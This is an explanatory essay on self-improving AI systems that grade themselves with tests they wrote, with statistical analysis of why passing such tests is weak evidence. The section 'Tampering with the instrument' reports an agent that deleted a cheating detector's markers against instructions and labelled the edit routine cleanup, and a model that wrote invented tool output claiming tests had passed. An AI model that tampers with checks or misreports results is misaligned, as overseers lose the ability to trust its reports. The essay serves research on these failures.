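# When a self-improving system passes its own tests: easier cases, narrower measures and shared mistakes

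## What a self-evaluating system is and what passing a test is meant to show

A self-improving AI system changes its own parts in response to experience and keeps the changes for later work. These parts may be the numerical weights of a neural network or the software around it, including program code, written instructions (prompts), stored notes and tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys both kinds of change and describes software changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. Most self-improving systems are now built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text and code. Many are coding agents, which let the model read and edit files and run commands.

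Some self-improving systems also judge the changes they make. They write, choose or edit the tests that determine whether a new version replaces the old one. Passing is supposed to be evidence that the new version will do better in real use. Programmers draw the same conclusion every day from tests they wrote themselves, and they are often right. But in a self-evaluating system, the same process makes the changes, sets the tests and judges the results, and there may be nobody outside it to notice a mistake.

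### One round of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. In one of its examples, a coding agent keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent finds this habit in its records and drafts a standing instruction to run tests before submitting. It tries the instruction on coding tasks held back for evaluation, and if the results meet the acceptance criteria, it keeps the instruction for all later work. The model's weights never change. Unlike a self-evaluating system, this agent is judged by fixed criteria that come from outside it.

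The policy is the program or model whose behaviour the system is trying to improve. Each round starts with an incumbent π, which is the most recently accepted version, and a set of tests T. The system proposes a candidate π′, often with a revised set of tests T′. A self-test is any test that the system wrote, chose or edited. Running the self-tests on the candidate gives a self-score, V(π′, T′), usually the fraction of tests passed. A gate is a rule that compares the self-score with a threshold or with the incumbent's score. If the candidate passes the gate, it becomes the incumbent for the next round. Otherwise the old version stays. In many systems the accepted version also writes its successor, so wrongly accepting a candidate can affect later versions too.

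What the developers care about is something else. The deployment distribution D is the range of situations in which the policy will really run, with their frequencies. Deployment performance is the policy's average score over that range:

J(π) = the expected value of score(π, s), for situations s drawn from D.

The gate should accept when J(π′) is greater than J(π), but it cannot compute either number. It uses the self-score as a proxy, a measure that stands in for what we want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program) as a proxy for working code. For the self-score to be a good proxy, the tested situations must resemble D, and the checks must approve only correct outputs. A system that writes its own tests must rely on its own understanding of the task to meet both conditions.

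### From proof to benchmark to self-written tests

The question of who judges the changes is older than language models. Douglas Lenat's early-1980s program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues repeat an objection that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of their survey, raised in 1987. He argued that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who did much of the judging by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand.

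Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced the person with mathematical proof. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, both part of the code that the machine may rewrite. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. This is a demanding comparison, because the utility of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a still better rewrite later.

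This standard of evidence is so strict that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. The proofs also hold only relative to axioms, which describe the hardware, the starting program, the environment and the utility function. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can adopt a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof. So even this design can fail because the program and its check rely on the same mistaken belief.

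*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with experiments, because in practice nobody can prove in advance that a change such as a new testing tool will help a coding agent. A tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another. The system starts with one simple coding agent built on a language model whose weights stay frozen. In each iteration it picks a parent agent from an archive, the parent analyses its evaluation logs and edits its own code, and the resulting child is tested on a coding benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, where an agent must repair real code repositories, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

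This system adds to its archive any child that compiles and can still edit code, and the child's benchmark score only affects how often it becomes a parent. A misleading score therefore wastes effort but doesn't remove a better agent. Zhang and colleagues openly state a larger assumption, that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding ability and that better coding ability means better self-modification. They tested part of this assumption by moving agents to a benchmark that played no role in their evolution. The agents improved on the new benchmarks too, but by different amounts. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

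People made both of those benchmarks, and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) identifies Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as later systems in this line of work that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) uses the term heuristic learning for an approach in which the system can edit its tests as well. A coding agent reads failures and logs, edits the policy, the tests or its stored notes, reruns everything, records the results and repeats the cycle.

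Weng had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build a rule-based player for the Atari game Breakout in this way. Over successive versions, the score rose from 99 to 387, 507, 839 and finally 864, the maximum. At 387, the program returned the ball well but sent it round a repeating path that hit no new bricks. It would have kept passing a self-test that checked only whether the paddle met the ball. A stalled game score and a video of the play, neither of which the agent had authored, revealed the fault.

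Even so, Weng has a good argument for letting the agent write tests. The agent can preserve an old skill as an explicit regression test (a check that something that used to work still works), so later edits are less likely to destroy the skill unnoticed. Weng also says such a system can get worse when a test is so narrow that the policy learns to exploit it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

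The general worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern's shorter 1997 version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the breakdown happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which can occur together.

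Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and affects every imperfect measure. If a measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, choosing the option with the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error, so the winner's true value tends to be lower than its score. If G and the error are independent and both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option that scores m has an expected true value of m/2. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a similar drop. Its best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50-task sample that was used to guide the search and 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Either luck in selection or adaptation to the sampled tasks would produce that drop, and these results are not enough to tell which did.

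In extremal Goodhart, a measure is related to the goal in the ordinary range, but that relation fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. A rule learned in ordinary weather for predicting damage from the gauge's readings then gives wrong predictions in a severe storm.

Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. For example, a teacher who simply raises pupils' grades changes the measure of learning without changing what the pupils know.

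Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which Manheim and Garrabrant mark as only supposedly historical, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

Not every failure of a self-evaluating system belongs under this last heading, because a system can fail without deliberately exploiting the measure like the cobra breeder. A gate that keeps whatever scores well will keep flattering tests along with good policies, whether or not any part of the system aims to produce flattering tests.

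### When the measure can change as well

In all these examples someone is optimising against a measure, and in the simplest ones the measure doesn't change. A fixed benchmark may become a worse guide as people optimise against it, but scores of 60% in March and 70% in May still refer to the same tasks. A system that edits its tests loses this basis for comparison. Pu and colleagues make the general point that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what it measures.

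A little algebra shows where the rise can come from. The change in self-score from one round to the next splits into two parts:

V(π′, T′) − V(π, T) = [V(π′, T′) − V(π, T′)] + [V(π, T′) − V(π, T)].

The first bracket is the difference between the two policies' scores on the new tests, and the second is the difference between the old policy's scores on the new and old tests. Suppose the old policy passes 6 tests out of 10, and the system deletes three of the four failing tests without changing the policy. The self-score rises from 60% to 86% (6 out of 7). The first bracket is zero, so the entire gain comes from the second.

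Running the incumbent on the new tests too would expose this trick, because the gate would then measure only the first bracket. But the new tests may still be a poor sample of real use, so a candidate can beat the incumbent on them and still do worse in deployment. Developers also can't simply forbid the system to delete tests, because some tests are wrong and others describe behaviour that the developers no longer want. A system that has learned a new skill also needs new tests for it, and the loop was automated because people cannot rewrite the specification after every edit.

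### One wrong program and three ways to pass it

One simple task for a program is to return the median of a list with an odd number of entries, which is the middle value once the list is sorted. For [9, 1, 5] the answer is 5. A candidate program that doesn't sort the list first returns the middle entry as given, which here is 1. If the lists in real use contain n different numbers in random order, the median is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the candidate has a 1 in n chance of being right. That is 33% for three entries, 20% for five and about 1% for 101. But it is easy to write tests on which the candidate scores 100%.

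One way is to test only lists with a single entry. The input [7] should give 7, and it does. The expected answer is correct and the check is exact, but the cases are so much easier than real use that a program returning the largest entry would also pass.

Another way is to use realistic lists but check only that the output is in the list. The median of an odd-length list always is, so a correct output must pass, but the check is narrower than the task. For [9, 1, 5], the output 1 passes even though the median is 5, and testing ten thousand more lists this way would not change the result.

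The candidate also passes if its author assumes that all inputs arrive sorted and writes tests to match, such as [1, 5, 9], [2, 2, 8] and perhaps a sorted list of 101 entries with some negative numbers. The suite looks thorough, but the author left sorting out of the program and unsorted lists out of the tests because of the same assumption.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) name these three possibilities as the alternatives to genuine improvement when an agent passes its own tests. The three can overlap. Sorted lists are also easier cases, at least for this candidate, and nobody could tell from the test file alone whether its author was lazy or mistaken. The membership check is adequate on one-entry lists, where the only member is the median, and too weak only on longer ones. A weak check may also come from a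 false belief about what the task requires.

The distinction still matters, because a repair that works for one suite can leave another exactly as it was:

| Repair | One-entry lists | Membership check | Sorted lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more tests of the same kind | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Draw the lists from real use | Exposes the error | No effect | Exposes it only if the expected answers do not rest on the same belief |
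| Require that at least half the entries are no larger than the output and at least half no smaller | No effect | Exposes the error | No effect |
| Find out from an outside source what inputs can occur | No effect unless someone then adds longer lists | No effect | Exposes the false belief |

The sorted-list suite is harder to fix because its author believes the inputs are sorted. Someone who tested one-entry lists for convenience will agree at once that the program fails on [9, 1, 5]. The sorted-list author may discard that list as malformed, or take its middle entry, 1, as the expected answer and record another pass. If asked to test more carefully, this author will write longer sorted lists. Exposing the mistake takes outside evidence, such as a log of real inputs with independently computed answers.

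### Tampering with the instrument

The test machinery works in all three median suites. An exact check would report a failure if it were given [9, 1, 5] and the correct expected answer. A different kind of false pass occurs when a change to the system stops the machinery from registering the failure.

Zhang and colleagues describe such a case in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model in their agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes imitated tool use when its input had grown very long. It wrote a command and the command's supposed result as plain text, without running anything. In one logged example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had never called the tool that runs them. The machine's task in the experiment was to fix this fault. To detect it, the software inserted special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers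 appeared in the model's own plain text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and the best possible score was 2.0.

Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 without cheating; its lineage had, among other things, tried removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The edit that achieved this removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, but the model's imitation of tool use remained unsolved. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", which makes it look like routine cleanup. The detector's own code was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent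 when the code was not hidden, but hiding it did not prevent the removal of the markers the detector relied on.

This case is like the teacher who raises the grades, and it needs a different remedy from the median suites. If the markers are restored and the same agent is run again, its score should fall. Restoring the tests would not help with the median program, because nobody had altered them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) therefore tracks edits to test files separately from failures on held-out tests, which the agent never saw. The benchmark gives coding agents an easy chance to edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers, and it also uses a language model to judge whether an agent cheated. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added little. One likely reason is that a failure on a held-out test looks much the same whether it comes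 from cheating or an honest mistake.

A policy can trigger a flaw in the evaluator without editing anything, a case that falls between a weak test and a doctored one. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns that the search may find inputs that get artificially high scores, for instance because of rounding errors or leaked test data. It advises users to validate the winning programs on held-out data after the search ends.

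## How much evidence a pass provides

A pass counts in a candidate's favour only if better candidates pass more often than worse ones, so a developer needs to know both pass rates. If 98% of good candidates and 95% of bad ones pass a suite (a set of tests), a pass barely helps to tell them apart. A developer who looks only at the 98% may well call the suite reliable.

### The likelihood ratio of a pass

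Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Leaving exact ties aside, suppose that every candidate is either better or worse in deployment than the incumbent. The odds that a candidate is better are the probability that it is better divided by the probability that it is worse, so a probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A pass changes the odds like this:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | better) / P(pass | worse).

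P(pass | better) is the fraction of better candidates that pass, and P(pass | worse) is the fraction of worse ones that pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the first divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If it is below 1, a pass is evidence that the candidate is worse.

If 30% of a system's proposals are improvements, the odds that a candidate is better are 0.43 before testing. When better candidates pass 98% of the time and worse ones pass 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.03. A pass then raises the odds to 0.44 and the probability that the candidate is better from 0.30 to about 0.31. If worse candidates pass only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.9, and a pass raises the odds to 2.1 and the probability to about 0.68.

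Lowering the second pass rate offers the most room for improvement. If every better candidate passed the first suite, instead of 98% of them, the probability that a passing candidate is better would still be 0.31. *The First Positive* (2022) gives an extreme medical example, a test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, everyone who tests positive has the condition. With one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. If the test also misses a tenth of the real cases, the share falls only to 4.5%.

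A failure on the first suite is more informative than a pass. Worse candidates fail 5% of the time and better ones 2%, so a failure lowers the probability that a candidate is better from 0.30 to 0.15. But only about 4% of candidates fail, so the system rarely gets this information.

### What the two rates look like in practice

To estimate the two rates, developers need candidates whose quality they already know from another source. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from programming competitions, rates its test suites this way rather than by the number of tests. It runs correct and incorrect solutions through each suite and reports the share of correct ones that pass and the share of incorrect ones that fail.

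Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, did something similar for automatic checkers of a customer-service agent. They compared each checker's verdicts on 80 recorded attempts at airline tasks with those of a trusted program, which in nearly all cases looked only at whether the database ended up in the right state. A language model acting as judge approved 10% of the failed attempts and rejected 21% of the successful ones, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of about 8. A checker that compared the agent's actions with a reference list approved 21% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes, for a ratio of about 4. These figures are for judging single attempts, and a checker could be better or worse at deciding whether a new version of the agent beats the old one.

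Wang and Qi also found that a checker in their own company's platform had stopped distinguishing between training sets. The checker was a language model that scored the sets' diversity and was instructed to mark down those dominated by a few tasks. In the deployed setting it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the set was, and it gave the same score when the researchers deleted every mention of the imbalance from its input. It raised no error, and people had assumed it worked because it always returned a score. A simple way to catch this failure is to remove the property a checker is meant to measure from its input and see whether the score changes.

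Even a carefully measured ratio can go out of date, because it depends on which candidates the system produces. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that developers use to train language models. In one study, a checker without access to reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Even if that checker had passed every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of a pass would have fallen from about 3.1 to 1.2. A self-improving system is supposed to get stronger, so its developers can't measure the ratio once and rely on it for the rest of the run.

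### A limit on gates that use only visible evidence

A natural response to a weak suite is to let the system think harder about the results. Guo and colleagues state a limit on how much this can achieve. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of everything the system can see when the candidate is non-regressing, meaning no worse than the incumbent. Let P₋ be the distribution of the same evidence when the candidate is regressing. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any single event:

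TV(P₊, P₋) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P₊(A) − P₋(A)|.

The total variation distance TV(P₊, P₋) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any gate that uses only this evidence, the false-rejection rate α and the false-acceptance rate β add up to at least 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

The proof is short. A gate accepts when the evidence falls in some set A, and rejects otherwise. It wrongly rejects a non-regressing candidate with probability 1 − P₊(A), and wrongly accepts a regressing one with probability P₋(A). Therefore

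α + β = 1 − P₊(A) + P₋(A) = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋),

since no event can have a difference larger than the maximum. A gate that makes some decisions at random is an average of gates like this one, so the bound holds for it as well.

Suppose the gate's only information is whether the candidate passed the first suite above. The probabilities of a pass differ by 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, as do the probabilities of a failure, so the distance is 0.03. The two error rates must therefore sum to at least 0.97, and at least one of them must be 0.485 or more. Accepting every candidate that passes reaches the minimum sum, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.95. Rejecting every candidate gives α = 1 and β = 0. For the suite that only 20% of worse candidates pass, the distance is 0.78 and the minimum sum is 0.22.

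Summarising or rescoring a test report cannot increase the distance, because every event that the system can define on the result was already an event on the report. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) derives the same bound for monitors that watch an agent at work. It notes that such a monitor usually receives only selected variables, counters and assertions. If these look the same in healthy and failing runs, the monitor cannot distinguish the runs, even if the full record would show the difference. Running a new test produces new evidence, which helps if better and worse candidates tend to get different results on it.

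### What the bound leaves open

Guo and colleagues say that the bound doesn't show that self-tests are uninformative in general. It depends on the distance, which may be large. The figure of 0.03 is for a gate that receives only pass or fail results. A system that can read the candidate's code and logs has more information, although it may not be capable enough to use it. Outside evidence helps only if it makes regressing candidates easier to recognise, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

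A test with a small distance can still give a decisive result. If it fails 5% of worse candidates and none of the better ones, the distance is only 0.05, but any candidate that fails is certainly worse. The test is well worth running, but a pass shouldn't give anyone confidence in a candidate.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak tests are good enough if they pass correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper summarises a checker by Youden's index J, the pass rate of correct answers minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. In its mathematical model, wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, though more slowly when J is low. At zero, training drifts, and below zero the wrong answers take over. Experiments with programming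 tasks and artificial errors also changed direction at zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) puts J well above zero for the weak but usable test suites that people deploy. However, it also found that the mistaken rewards clustered on particular tasks, which an average hides.

The first suite has a J of 0.03, so by this argument it should still work, only slowly. I don't think that conclusion holds for a gate that replaces the whole incumbent. Training of this kind compares many answers to the same question and nudges the model towards those that score above average, whereas the gate makes one decision about one candidate. When 30% of proposals are better than the incumbent, the gate accepts about 96% of all proposals, and 69% of those it accepts are worse than the version they replace. If gains and losses are about the same size, the policy gets worse on average, even though each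 pass is some evidence of improvement.

### Saturation

When every candidate passes every test, the suite is saturated. Both pass rates are 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 1 and the score can no longer rank candidates. A gate that requires a higher score than the incumbent's will then reject every candidate. A gate that also accepts equal scores will accept any candidate that still passes every test, even if it performs worse in deployment.

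Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a public benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are close but that level is still far off, they call it stagnation. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

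Models may all score near the top of a test suite because they have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues note, and a saturated suite is still useful for regression testing. But developers can't tell from a full mark alone whether the policy is excellent or the tests are easy. This is a particular problem for self-tests, because a system that edits both policy and tests can reach the full mark very early. Guo and colleagues use the term "failure to discover" for cases where the self-tests are saturated but the agent has not yet found a useful policy.

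More tests can restore some of the lost ability to tell policies apart, if they are the right kind. Suppose one policy fails in 1% of real situations and another in 3%. On 20 randomly chosen situations, the first has an 82% chance of a perfect score and the second 54%, so a perfect score favours the better policy by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. On 200 situations, the chances fall to 13% and 0.2%, and the ratio rises to about 59.

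### What a run of passes establishes

Often there is only one candidate policy to assess, and it has passed all n of its tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest failure rate compatible with the results at the 95% confidence level. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using 3/n, now known as the rule of three, to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication. They gave it for n above 30.

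| Passes without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

A program that passes all ten of its tests could still fail a quarter of the time. The limit also applies only to the candidate, so it has to be compared with the incumbent's failure rate. If the incumbent fails in 1% of cases, a candidate with 100 straight passes could still fail three times as often, and it takes about 300 straight passes to rule out that it fails more often than the incumbent.

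The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which can only be calculated by starting from a prior, as with the odds above. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that an upper limit chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions. For example, if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate after 100 straight passes would be about 1%. Someone who used the 3% limit as the candidate's failure rate would reject it in favour of an incumbent known to fail 2% of the time, although the candidate is probably better.

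The rule rests on two conditions, and self-tests usually violate both. The first is that the cases come from the deployment distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real operation. A system that makes up its own cases isn't sampling from that distribution. The median program that doesn't sort would pass 300 one-entry lists, but that wouldn't show that it fails on fewer than 1% of real lists.

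Choosing cases deliberately is still a sensible way to find bugs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, discuss this for self-driving cars, where testers prefer dangerous scenarios to millions of uneventful miles. They argue that neither approach is always better at improving safety. But covering every type of scenario on a list isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, which also depends on how often each type occurs. They cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so a tester could fix many of them and hardly make the system more reliable.

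The other condition is that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The tests are independent if λ equals the overall failure rate. A program that fails 10% of the time has a 0.2% chance of passing 59 independent tests. If λ is 0.9, failures come in long runs and the chance rises to 47%. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance is 90%, the same as for a single test.

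The right n is therefore the number of separate cases, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. Wang and Qi's language-model judge wrongly approved 4 of 42 failed attempts, but all four were attempts at the same task. The upper limit on its false-approval rate is about 20% if each run counts as a case, but about 37% if each task does. They calculate that showing the rate is no higher than 5% would require a judge to make no false approvals on about 59 different tasks that the agent had failed.

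## Tests drawn from easier cases than deployment

The median program that didn't sort its input scored 100% on one-entry lists because they were much easier than real lists. Most test suites include some hard cases, but fewer than real use does. That can be enough for a system's score on its own tests to rise while its policy gets worse.

### One set of success rates, two averages

Suppose that a policy π succeeds in situation s with probability r(π, s). Let Q(s) be the share of tests that present situation s, and D(s) the share of deployment in which it occurs. If the tests' expected answers are correct, the self-score and deployment performance are averages of the same success rates with different weights:

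V(π) = Σ Q(s) · r(π, s)  and  J(π) = Σ D(s) · r(π, s).

V here is the self-score to expect on average, since any particular run of the tests adds some luck.

Suppose a task has only easy and hard cases, and the incumbent succeeds on 98% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Half the cases in deployment are hard, but only 5% of the tests are. The self-score is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941, while deployment performance is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.59. The system now proposes a candidate that solves every easy case but only 5% of the hard ones.

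| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Self-score (5% hard) | Deployment performance (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.941 | 0.59 |
| Candidate | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.9525 | 0.525 |

A gate that compares self-scores will accept the candidate, and deployment performance will fall by 6.5 percentage points. The tests include 19 easy cases for every hard one, so a one-point gain on easy cases offsets a 19-point loss on hard cases. In deployment, the same gain offsets only a one-point loss. The candidate gained 2 points on easy cases and lost 15 on hard ones, which raises its test score but lowers its performance in deployment.

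The tests could rank the two versions correctly without matching deployment exactly. The two versions tie when 2/17 of the tests (about 12%) are hard. Above that share, the incumbent has the higher expected score.

### How far apart the two averages can be

The gap V(π) − J(π) is the sum of [Q(s) − D(s)] · r(π, s) over all situations. It is largest when the policy always succeeds in the situations that the tests over-represent and always fails in those they under-represent. The gap then equals the sum of the positive differences between Q and D, which is the total variation distance between them. Therefore

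|V(π) − J(π)| ≤ TV(Q, D).

In the example, the distance is 0.45. The incumbent's gap is 0.351 and the candidate's is 0.4275, so the candidate is closer to the worst case.

Comparing two versions is harder, because a candidate may improve in the situations that the tests over-represent and get worse in the others. Its lead in self-score can overstate its lead in deployment by up to twice the distance. If the distance is 0.45, only a self-score lead of more than 0.90 would guarantee that the candidate is better in deployment. The bound is of little practical use unless the tests already resemble deployment closely, and a system that doesn't know D can't calculate the distance.

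Total variation also counts differences that may not matter to any policy under consideration, such as the colour of the paper on which someone printed a form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave a bound that ignores such differences. It applies to classifiers that choose between two labels. Let ε_Q(h) and ε_D(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the test and deployment distributions, and let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, the bound is

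ε_D(h) ≤ ε_Q(h) + ½ d(Q, D) + λ.

Two classifiers in H may disagree more often under one of the distributions Q and D than under the other. The distance d(Q, D) is twice the largest such difference for any pair in H. If the colour of the paper doesn't affect how often any pair disagrees, it adds nothing to the distance. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both distributions that any single classifier in H can reach. If no classifier in H does well on both, a low error on the tests is little evidence of a low error in deployment.

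A developer can estimate d from unlabelled examples, which makes the bound more practical than one based on total variation. But some of those examples must come from deployment, and λ also depends on the correct labels there. A system that has seen only its own tests has neither the deployment examples nor their labels, so it can't calculate the bound.

### Reweighting, and the cases that have no weight

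If the developer knows both distributions, they can correct the score with importance weighting, which counts each test in proportion to how under-represented its situation is, using the weight D(s)/Q(s). In the example, each easy test gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each hard test gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. The incumbent's weighted score is then 0.59, which is correct. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to model a developer who samples tasks from one distribution but expects an evaluator to draw them from another.

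That result holds only on average. In a suite of 100 tests, five are hard, and each counts as ten. One lucky pass on a hard test moves the weighted score by 10 points, more than the 6.5 points that separate the two versions. Reweighting removes the bias, but it doesn't provide the evidence that more hard tests would.

When the tests contain no hard cases, Q(s) is zero for those cases, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. The incumbent's self-score would be 0.98, but its deployment performance could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.99, depending on its unmeasured success rate on hard cases.

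Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) show how such a gap can persist in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They trained a small language model to misread "at most n" as "less than n", then let it improve on counting tasks it wrote itself. In some runs, the answers came from a copy of the model without the misreading. The misreading then became less common, but a different error grew. When n did not appear in the list, the model increasingly counted the nearest larger number as well, and after three rounds it overcounted in 18% to 38% of samples on such lists. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks that the models with the planted misreading had written used a list without n, so the system's own tasks could hardly have exposed the new error.

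Even when the researchers then asked the model for lists that leave out n, it produced none in the 2,061 tasks they could check. The model without the misreading produced such lists in 27% of its tasks. The experiment partly caused this omission, because every example the researchers used to plant the misreading had n in the list.

### How tests become easy without anyone intending it

Deleting failed tests raises the self-score and can also leave an easier mix of cases than deployment, because most failures are on hard cases. Suppose the incumbent from the example runs on 100 tests that match deployment, 50 easy and 50 hard, and fails about 40 of the hard tests and one of the easy ones. If the system classifies those 41 tests as faulty and deletes them, 49 easy and 10 hard tests remain, and the share of hard cases falls from 50% to 17%. Relaxing a test, for instance by allowing a larger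 error or more time, has a similar effect.

Tests can also be easier than real use because their conditions are cleaner. Suppose a program makes 50 requests to a remote service in each run. The service always answers during tests, but in real use one request in a hundred gets no reply. If these failures are independent, about 39% of real runs will include at least one. A program that can't handle a missing reply will fail in all of those runs, even though it passed every test. The agents that Guo and colleagues studied also faced a final evaluation with game conditions they had not seen while writing their tests.

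Whoever writes a program also tends to test the situations they had in mind while writing it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a code-search tool. The specification required the search command to accept several files. The model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that gave it only one, so a version that ignored the second file passed.

### What coding agents leave out of their tests

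That example comes from a benchmark of 165 open-source command-line applications. A coding agent receives a detailed description of what an application should do and writes a complete test suite for it. Egashira and colleagues then run the suite on the correct application and on an average of 74 faulty versions, called mutants, each violating one requirement. They report the share of tests that pass on the correct application (the validity rate) and the share of mutants that at least one valid test catches (the mutation score).

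| Model behind the agent | Valid tests | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Most of the tests were correct, and the stronger agents could build nearly the whole application from the same description. But their suites did not reliably distinguish a correct program from a slightly wrong one. Even if every correct program passed the best agent's suite, a correct program would be only about 2.2 times as likely to pass as one of these mutants (1 divided by 0.445).

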